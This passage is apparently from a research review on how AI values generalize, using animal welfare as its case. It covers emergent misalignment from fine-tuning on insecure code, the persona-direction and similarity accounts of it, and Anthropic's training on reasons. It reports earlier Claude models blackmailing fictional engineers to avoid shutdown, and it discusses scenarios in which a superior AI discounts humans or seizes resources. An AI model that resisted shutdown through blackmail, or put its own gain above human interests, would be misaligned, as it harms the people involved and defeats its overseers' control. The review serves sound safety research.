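The model may also have learned a weaker value than the one intended. In the documents, kindness to animals nearly always led to good results. A model could learn from them that sensible organizations consider welfare because it improves their results, which would give it no reason to spare an animal when doing so would worsen those results. The scores partly fit this reading. The copy trained on documents was better than the copy trained on exchanges at thinking about the scale of harm and its later effects, but slightly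 worse at explaining trade-offs and offering less harmful alternatives.

### Later training that wears the value away

Commercial assistants are later trained on far more than 5,000 examples, and the subject of those examples seems to matter. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama model that had been through the animal midtraining and fine-tuned two copies on 5,000 examples each. One was trained on Dolly, a collection of everyday requests with helpful answers, and the other on programming problems.

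On the 30 English questions in a newer version of ANIMA, the model scored 60.2% before this fine-tuning. The copy trained on programming scored 65.2%, a gain that could be due to chance, while the copy trained on helpfulness fell to 35.7%. Before the helpfulness training, the model acknowledged animals' ability to feel in 83% of the answers where it was relevant, and afterward in 33%. The three versions ranked in the same order in other languages, even though all the fine-tuning examples were in English.

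Seawell and colleagues offer two explanations. New training may interfere most with whatever uses the same internal representations, and everyday conversation is closer to ethics than programming is. Training for helpfulness may also teach a model to give users what they ask for, and users rarely ask about animal welfare.

Part of the drop could be due to style. ANIMA rewards answers for the considerations they mention, so a model that learned to answer briefly would lose points whatever its values were. The helpfulness copy also did badly on a moral reasoning test that is mostly about subjects other than animals. It scored 46.4% on the English questions, against 71.9% for the programming copy, and was especially poor at explaining trade-offs. That looks like a broader change than a loss of concern for animals. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the animal documents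 would help distinguish these explanations, but Seawell and colleagues used only models that had seen them.

Training on programming also failed to preserve the value under a different training method. Seawell and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which favors outputs that a second model scores highly. After only 1,500 examples, the helpfulness copy scored 15.4% on the full set of 114 questions in many languages, and the programming copy scored 30.3%. The original model's scores on the English and other questions average about 44%.

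### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

Bad behavior can spread much further than the people training a model intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning answers that were harmful or hostile to people, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model might say that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment.

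The 20% comes from eight questions Betley and colleagues selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was the same, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about why someone would write it.

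The same may be true of moral text. A thousand pork recipes could come from people who don't care about pigs or people who have never thought about them, and what a model learns might depend on which kind of writer the surrounding text suggests.

### A change of character

Nadaf argues that harmful fine-tuning uses a representation of reckless characters that the model already has. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, with instructions that described the speaker first as dangerously reckless and then as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences lay in largely the same few directions across four subject areas, including code and medicine.

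If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length one, they can be removed from the model's activity h at each step by calculating

h′ = h − VVᵀh.

When Nadaf removed the directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model with no harmful training raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

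These are strong results, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior in its training examples. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, which would make it less surprising that misalignment didn't spread. Removing the directions after the harmful training cut misalignment by only about a third. In this smaller model, judged answers did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the course version.

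### Ordinary generalization

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that a general change of character is the wrong explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the harmful training examples in the model's internal activity before the harmful training began:

distance = 1 − cos(activity for the question, average activity for the training examples).

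After the training, the models' answers were more harmful the closer the question was to the training examples. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 in the same models before the training. These figures overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because Li and colleagues correlated the averages of groups of up to 20 questions and chose the layer of each model that gave the best result.

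The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, broad misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Models that they only told to act evil showed no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness, so harmful fine-tuning does something different from making a model play an evil character in every context.

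The two accounts agree more than their titles suggest. Nadaf found that three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had changed in nearly the same way. Li and colleagues also found strong similarities among models trained on advice, but almost none between those models and ones trained on insecure code. A model may have an internal representation of a reckless adviser that becomes active mainly when a question looks like a request for advice.

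Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. A model's internal activity for a question before harmful fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterward. In another experiment, they fine-tuned on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment, and training on the most popular answers caused less of it. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself disturbing what the model learned in safety training.

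Fine-tuning can also make a model's moral answers less consistent. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters, with each question repeated ten times. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four models, the stability score for repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the loss occurred even without harmful content.

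### Predictions for mixed moral examples

Suppose that developers fine-tune a model on writing by people who condemn cruelty to dogs and also give cheerful advice on raising pigs. A user then asks about farming the unknown animal from the sea floor. The accounts of emergent misalignment suggest different answers:

| Account | What the model would learn | What it would say about the unknown animal |
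|---|---|---|
| Change of character (Nadaf) | To write like someone who loves dogs and eats pork | What such a person would say, which probably depends on whether people think of the animal as food |
| Ordinary generalization (Li and colleagues) | To treat new questions like the most similar training examples | An answer like the pig advice if the user asks about stocking density, and like the dog passages if the user asks about cruelty |
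| Collapse of characters (Costa and Vicente) | To play characters less distinctly | More extreme answers that change when the user asks again |

None of these researchers tested such predictions. They trained models on harmful or harmless examples, not on examples that mix moral views. Costa and Vicente's account may apply only when the examples are harmful.

If the change-of-character account is right, contradictions in the training text would not stop a value from spreading. Millions of people love dogs and eat pork, so a model could easily recognize this kind of person and copy their other opinions too. The whole inconsistent pattern could spread, perhaps as easily as a principle would. If the examples came from two separate groups of writers, the model might learn two characters and choose between them based on something like the user's tone.

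Researchers could compare the first two accounts by asking the fine-tuned model about subjects far from its examples, such as zoos or leather shoes. If the model has adopted a character, it should answer as dog lovers who eat pork typically do. If it has generalized by similarity, its answers should have changed less on these subjects than on farming.

Spreading the contradiction over more subjects might also strengthen it. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad training data among four subject areas. This shifted the model's probabilities toward misaligned answers slightly more than the areas' separate effects could together explain, although the judged answers did not clearly confirm it. By analogy, a model that learned double standards about pigs, fish and horses might apply them to a new animal more readily than one that learned them only about pigs.

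### Training on reasons

Developers would like good values to spread as widely as the effects of training on insecure code did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to achieve this after earlier Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and averaged how often it did so.

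| Training examples | Amount of text | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude declines and explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

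In the second and third rows, Claude always declines to misbehave. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions about values when they generated the answers, then removed the instructions before training. The advice examples were less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios resembling the test.

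Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of the models that covered other kinds of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like those in the test did not improve the audit results. The model trained on advice did better than the other experimental models.

The researchers conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than only demonstrating the behavior. That seems plausible, but the quality of the answers also made a large difference. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Training on the advice therefore did little without the rewriting, and we can't tell how much of the benefit came from better reasons and how much from better judgment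 about what to do.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas the animal documents lost their advantage after further training. The type of later training may explain the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, while the ordinary examples that Brazilek and Tidmarsh used did not reinforce consideration of animals.

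Even so, the good behavior depended partly on the AI's name. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. After the document training, models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. A model can apparently learn a value as a fact about a character without always acting as that character.

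In December 2026, seven months after these results, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both assessments can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and reported which carried over best. The obvious method, training on cases like the test, did not carry over well. Developers adding a new value, such as concern for animals, should probably expect the poor generalization Lindsey describes unless they do similar work to find a method that carries over to new cases.

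All of Anthropic's examples supported a single set of principles, and none of these experiments trained a model on conflicting reasons. If training on reasons spreads a value to more new cases than training on examples of behavior does, the same could be true of reasons for eating meat. A recipe shows only that someone cooks pork, but a model could apply a reason such as "it's natural to eat animals" to any animal, including one it has never read about.

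### Values that the world can't correct

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that the shopper's values can't be determined from her behavior, has written a series of posts on how AI systems extend human values to new situations. In *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), he argues that most of the ways AI alignment could fail are failures to do this well. In the next post (Armstrong, 2026), he argues for building this ability deliberately.

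Extending values is harder than extending beliefs about facts because observation can't correct the mistakes. Suppose a model predicts that the unknown animal from the sea floor has gills. A biologist can check whether it does. If the model concludes that it is fine to farm the animal, no such check will show whether the model was right. People can object, but they base their objections on the same inconsistent judgments that the model learned from.

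Moral conclusions can still be checked against the facts and for consistency. If the model's answer in favor of farming the animal relied on the claim that the animal couldn't feel pain, biologists could show that the claim was false. Someone could also point out that the answer conflicts with the model's answers about dogs. But once the facts are settled, there may be several consistent ways to extend a set of values, as with the two friends who disagreed about the chimpanzee. Human values have the same problem, yet people agree about many new cases, and a model that extended values the way most people do would at least make familiar mistakes.

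A model also has to recognize that a case is new. It usually works from someone else's description, which can leave out what matters most. A company that wants to farm the animal might call it "a soft-bodied marine crop" and ask about harvesting schedules. A model could have learned all the arguments about animal suffering and still not apply them, because the request doesn't mention an animal that flinches when injured. A careful person unfamiliar with this crop would probably ask what it was.

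The evidence is mixed on whether models identify moral issues that a prompt doesn't point out. In the simulated corn harvest, models spared animals that the game pointed out but seemed to overlook the theft of corn. One of ANIMA's criteria is whether an answer mentions large-scale harm to animals that the question leaves out. The copy trained on documents did slightly worse on this criterion than the copy trained on exchanges, though its overall score was much higher.

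More capable models will probably get better at recognizing unfamiliar cases. That would help only if they responded by asking for more information or leaving the decision to a person. Training for helpfulness could discourage this, because users who ask about harvesting schedules tend to want an answer, not a question about whether the crop can suffer.

### What makes the difference

In these experiments, training spread furthest when it taught the model something general, such as a reason or a kind of character, and when the new questions resembled the training examples. Training on examples that showed only the right behavior spread much less. Values that spread widely didn't always last. The documents that led the model to extend its concern from animals to humans also lost their advantage on ANIMA within 5,000 examples.

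We can't tell from these results what inconsistency does, because none of the researchers varied how consistent the moral examples were. The animal documents all favored animals, Anthropic's examples all followed one constitution, and Betley and colleagues compared code that was all insecure with code that was all secure or all written for a course.

A direct experiment would be fairly cheap with a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could write three sets of documents of equal length about familiar animals. In the first set, every author would object to farming any animal that can suffer. In the second, half the authors would object and half would defend it. In the third, every author would object to farming some animals but defend farming others that are just as capable of suffering. After training a copy of the model on each set, the researchers could ask all three copies about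 the animal from the sea floor, both in the style of each group of authors and in a neutral style. If the copy trained on divided authors changed its answer with the style of the question, it would have learned to use style to choose which view to give. If the copy trained on inconsistent authors based its answer about whether the animal's suffering matters on whether people eat it, it would have learned their double standard and applied it to an animal none of them had written about.

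## Whether a model would apply the human treatment of animals to humans

People often defend eating pigs by saying that pigs are less intelligent than humans. A far more intelligent AI could apply the same reasoning to humans. Sam Tucker-Davis, who runs the nonprofit Open Paws, which trains AI systems to take animals into account, warned in a 2023 post, *The Existential Risk of Speciesist Bias in AI*, that such a system might see us as we see animals, "justifying harming or exploiting us because we are the less intelligent species". The historian Yuval Noah Harari drew a similar comparison in a passage reproduced by Quotewise, but added that the analogy isn't perfect.

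The argument has four premises:

1. From what people write and do, a model can learn that more capable beings may use less capable ones.
2. The model learns this as a general rule, and not as a rule about what humans may do.
3. Some AI will be far more capable than humans.
4. That AI will act on the rule.

If all four are true, the AI would treat human interests roughly as humans treat the interests of animals. This could mean several things, since people pamper dogs, keep elephants in reserves and slaughter pigs. Tucker-Davis is thinking of exploitation and habitat destruction.

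The third premise is a forecast, and it is reasonable if "capable" means good at reasoning and getting things done, since AI systems already do better than people at many intellectual tasks. But some people rank animals below humans based on how much a being can feel, and by that standard an AI that felt nothing would rank below a chicken. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think it is not unreasonable to predict that AI systems will soon match or surpass humans in conscious practical deliberation. Because that prediction includes consciousness, it is much harder to check than one about performance alone.

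### What people write about the strong and the weak

Good evidence shows that people use less capable animals and cite the animals' simpler minds as a reason, but intelligence explains the practice poorly. Most people in the rescue dilemmas favored humans over equally capable chimpanzees, and hardly anyone thinks that clever people may use less clever ones. Human text often describes duties to infants, patients and the very old, who are all less capable than their caregivers. It also contains the arguments of slaveholders who claimed to be superior, and a great deal of later writing that condemns them.

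People have also become concerned about more kinds of animals over time. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) describes how debates about animal sentience began with mammals and spread to other vertebrates, then to octopuses and lobsters, which a 2022 British law protects. These animals still have far weaker protections than humans do. A model could learn from this history that animals count for less, or that people keep discovering they were wrong about which animals deserve concern.

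People who imagine meeting beings more capable than themselves don't usually accept that those beings would be entitled to eat them. A reader commenting on a post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagined a mutation that turned cows into brilliant inventors who might try to eat humans, and thought people would feel entitled to exterminate them. Another reader rejected ranking beings by capacity, because in the Jewish and Christian tradition human dignity comes from being made in God's image.

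A model could therefore find the rule in the first premise somewhere in its training text. But "humans may use animals" would better summarize what people write and do, and it doesn't imply that anyone may use humans.

### Which rule would carry over

Only humans decide whether to eat pork, so "less capable than humans" and "less capable than the one deciding" describe the same animals in nearly all human text. The two rules cover different beings only when the one deciding is more capable than a human.

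| Rule | A person deciding about a pig | A more capable AI deciding about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Beings less capable than humans count for less | Pig counts for less | Person keeps full weight |
| Beings less capable than the one deciding count for less | Pig counts for less | Person counts for less |
| Humans come first | Pig counts for less | Person comes first |
| Each kind puts its own members first | Pig counts for less | Person comes second |
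| Separate rules for people, pets and livestock | Livestock rules apply | Person keeps a person's protection |

Only the second and fourth rules would lead the AI to discount people. To apply either, it would also have to put itself in the position that humans occupy in the text. It might do so, but a model that learned from human writers might just as easily keep using "we" to mean humans.

A model could learn to rank humans above animals, or it could learn the reason for the ranking. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on moral dilemmas, includes a ranking with humans first, animals next and robots last. One justification it gives is that human welfare is arguably more complex than animal welfare, which is more complex than a robot's. A model that learned only the ranking would always put humans first, but one that learned the justification would put a robot first if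 the robot's welfare became more complex than ours. Anthropic's experiments suggest that teaching a model reasons can generalize to new cases better than showing it examples of behavior, so giving it a careless reason for putting humans first could be riskier than giving it none.

The evidence for the second premise is indirect. Several models in the disease dilemmas favored a chimpanzee over a less capable human, which is what they would do if they followed a general rule about capacity. Training on kindness to animals also made a Llama model more compassionate toward humans, so values about animals can carry over to humans. But nobody seems to have published a test in which a model chooses between a human and a being more capable than any human.

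Developers also train models directly to treat people well. Anyone making the argument would have to explain why an analogy with pigs should override so much direct instruction about people.

### Whether a more capable being could matter more

Suppose a model did conclude that it mattered more than people. It might be right. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways in which a being could have higher moral standing than a human:

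- It could have much more of something that already counts, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to enjoy friendship and creative work.
- It could have a valuable capacity that we can't even conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency.
- It could be hard to count as one individual. An AI that split into a hundred copies and later merged again might deserve as much consideration as one person, a hundred people or some number in between.

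Schwitzgebel answers the first possibility by proposing a capacity threshold. Plausibly, some level of a capacity is good enough, and a being far above it would be our equal. We don't give extra consideration to moody people because they feel more joy and misery than calm people, or to people who are unusually rational. This reply doesn't help much with the other two possibilities. A threshold for rationality doesn't apply to a capacity we have never imagined, and we can't apply "one person, one vote" without knowing how many persons there are.

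A being could also get more weight in practice without having a higher status, because it had more to lose. An AI with far richer experiences than ours might be such a being.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan defended the threshold in 2009, and Agar (2012) responds to him in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. For Buchanan, a person is a being that can reason about what to do and be held accountable for it. How well it reasons makes no difference to its status, so greatly improving someone's reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI, arguing that we owe less to other sentient beings than to persons, and that an AI must reach the human level to count as a person.

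Agar uses a distinction from Thomas Douglas to challenge Buchanan. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's moral status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't change it, but very large ones might. A weak threshold is like a language school's entry requirement for intermediate Spanish, where students of different levels share a class but much better students might belong in the advanced one. If every human reasoner falls within one range, human equality is consistent with both kinds of threshold. A model therefore can't learn from text about human equality which kind is correct, much as a reader can't tell from the first five counts in the circle puzzle which formula produced them.

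Buchanan also thinks persons are inviolable, and it is hard to see how anyone could be owed more than that. Jeff McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees. It may be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town, but it might be wrong to sacrifice a higher being even to save that many people.

No one can say what would qualify a being for this higher status. Agar thinks we should expect this, because beings that lack a cognitive ability can't properly understand it. He suggests deferring to sincere beings who are much more intelligent than us, just as he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1, and other people can check the proof. An AI that told us it mattered more than we do would be judging its own case, as humans do when they rank themselves above pigs. Agar concludes that we shouldn't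 create beings with this status, because their needs would take precedence over ours.

Even a correct ranking wouldn't justify treating humans as farmers treat pigs. Shelly Kagan ranks animals below people and still condemns factory farming. To reach the argument's conclusion, a model would have to copy how people treat the beings they rank lower, including practices that many people think are wrong.

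### From a view to an action

Models' statements about animals poorly predict how they act toward animals, so their statements about humans might also poorly predict how they would treat humans. In the writing tests by Jotautaitė and colleagues, models were more willing to justify harming farmed animals than other animals, but in the simulated corn harvest by Brazilek and colleagues, every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The categories don't match exactly, because the other animals in the writing tests included cats, dogs and dolphins. Models' actions also varied from one test to another. Of the four models that took both the harvest test and the travel-booking test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at avoiding harm when booking trips and the worst when driving a tractor.

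More capable models did not treat animals worse. When the instructions mentioned morality, GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn and killed only three animals. GPT-4o mini, a much older and weaker model, ran down 98.8% of the animals it met.

In these tests, the models were working for someone else. A model that runs over a pig to save a farmer fuel may be doing its job badly, but it isn't using the pig for its own benefit. The fourth premise requires an AI to use people for its own purposes, against its training to help them. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes the Shepherd Test, which would examine how an AI treats weaker agents that it creates or manipulates. Its results would be more relevant to this premise than those from the cornfield tests.

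Some earlier Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. This is evidence that a model may harm people in a simulation to protect itself, but it doesn't show that the model was following a rule about how to treat less capable beings, since people also blackmail their equals.

An AI could also harm people without any view about their moral status, just as loggers can destroy a chimpanzee's forest without any view about chimpanzees. AI Impacts quotes Joe Carlsmith's summary of what he calls the second species argument: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." In this argument, the danger comes from sharing the planet with something more powerful whose goals may differ from ours. Carlsmith says the argument is far from airtight, but it doesn't depend on the first two premises, so a model that respected animals could still be dangerous to people.

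Van Belle suggests that a powerful AI might treat humans well in the hope that its own, more capable successor would treat it well in turn. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle, called "recurprocity", but is equally confident that an AI would put its own needs above ours, and says that no empirical evidence supports any of the proposed principles. The hope also seems a weak motive, because people could spare pigs in the hope that some future superior being would spare people, and very few have stopped eating pork for that reason.

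### The opposite prediction

A model might instead resolve the conflict in its training text in favor of animals. If it kept the principle that suffering matters regardless of species and rejected the human practice of ignoring it in pigs, it would extend concern to every animal that can suffer, and to AI systems if they could suffer too. Humans would then have little to fear from being less intelligent than the model.

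This prediction has some support, since the models tested on the Speciesism Scale showed less speciesism than people do. But the same models wrote about killing pigs while refusing to write about killing dogs, and pretraining doesn't push a model toward either view. A model could also become consistent by giving up the principle.

Some people want developers to build AI that is concerned for more than humans. In the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare* (2024), Brian Kateman, who co-founded a group that encourages people to eat fewer animal products, proposes "sentient alignment", in which AI acts in the interests of all beings that can feel. He says this might mean closing zoos, banning animal testing or destroying some ecosystems to reduce the suffering of wild animals. He quotes Peter Singer as saying that the interests of animals or AI might sometimes outweigh ours, and that this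 would still be a good outcome. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues more cautiously that AI should weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of other animals, and may eventually need a framework for sharing the world with digital minds.

Many people would object. National Review's *Peter Singer Decries AI "Speciesism"* (2025) calls the idea of speciesism misanthropic and mocks the complaint that AI systems have learned it. Even people sympathetic to animals might balk at the idea's implications. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that an ordinary panel of citizens would never agree to raze London to prevent the enormous number of animal and insect deaths there each year, and they ask why not. They doubt that an alien weighing the interests of every being on Earth that might be sentient would give humans the same priority. They also discuss Jeff Sebo's suggestion that humans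 might one day have to "live primarily in service of others".

Greater concern for others does not guarantee that humans survive, either. Qureshi and Wiblin describe an interview in which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines moral arguments that could make human extinction look desirable but concludes that we should remain committed to humanity's survival. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) warns that an AI designed to be friendly might find what it believes are the correct values and decide that humans don't matter at all.

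It is hard to decide how much weight human objections should have. People who profit from a practice often object to ending it, so an objection doesn't prove the AI wrong. But an AI can make mistakes too, and people who had lost the power to overrule it couldn't correct them. It could avoid this problem by telling people it thinks they are wrong and letting them decide. The pigs would be no better off unless people changed their minds, which is a serious drawback if the AI is right.

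### Dividing up the land

Suppose a county asks an AI more capable than any human to decide how to use a piece of land. It could hold homes for 1,000 people, a pig farm or a wetland. The homes would add 10 units of well-being to each resident's life. The farm would give 30,000 people cheaper pork, worth 0.5 units each, but cost each of 5,000 pigs 8 units. The wetland would give 100,000 small wild animals 0.5 units each. These numbers are invented, but they let us compare the two predictions. If w is the weight of an animal's well-being compared with a human's, the scores are:

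homes = 1,000 × 10 = 10,000

farm = 30,000 × 0.5 − 5,000 × 8 × w = 15,000 − 40,000w

wetland = 100,000 × 0.5 × w = 50,000w

| Weight of an animal's well-being | Homes | Farm | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 14,600 | 500 |
| 0.15 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 10,000 | −25,000 | 50,000 |

Suppose the AI has learned to treat humans as humans treat animals. It gives human well-being 0.01 of the weight of its own, and animal well-being 0.01 of the weight of human well-being. Each score in the first row falls to a hundredth of its value, giving 100 for the homes, 146 for the farm and 5 for the wetland. The farm still scores highest, so the AI makes the same choice as someone who gives humans full weight and animals very little.

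The difference appears only when the AI has its own use for the land. If a data center there would be worth 200 units to the AI, an AI that discounts humans would take the land, because 200 is more than 146. An AI that gave humans full weight would leave the farm alone, because 200 is less than 14,600. An AI's choices between people, pigs and frogs therefore can't show whether it discounts people relative to itself, so a test would have to give the AI something to gain.

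An AI that gave equal concern to animals would choose the wetland, and people would get neither the homes nor the cheap pork. But the choice of the wetland depends on whether wild animals' lives are good. Many die very young, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that Sebo doubts insects have good lives on balance. If each animal in the wetland lost 0.5 units instead of gaining 0.5, the wetland would score −50,000 and the same AI would build the homes.

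Under equal concern, people could also lose the land if there were enough AI systems. A data center worth 200 units to one AI would score lower than the homes. But if the data center ran a million copies that each gained 0.2 units, and each copy counted as a separate individual, it would score 200,000, more than any other option. An AI that simply put humans first would reject the data center in both cases and would probably build the pig farm.
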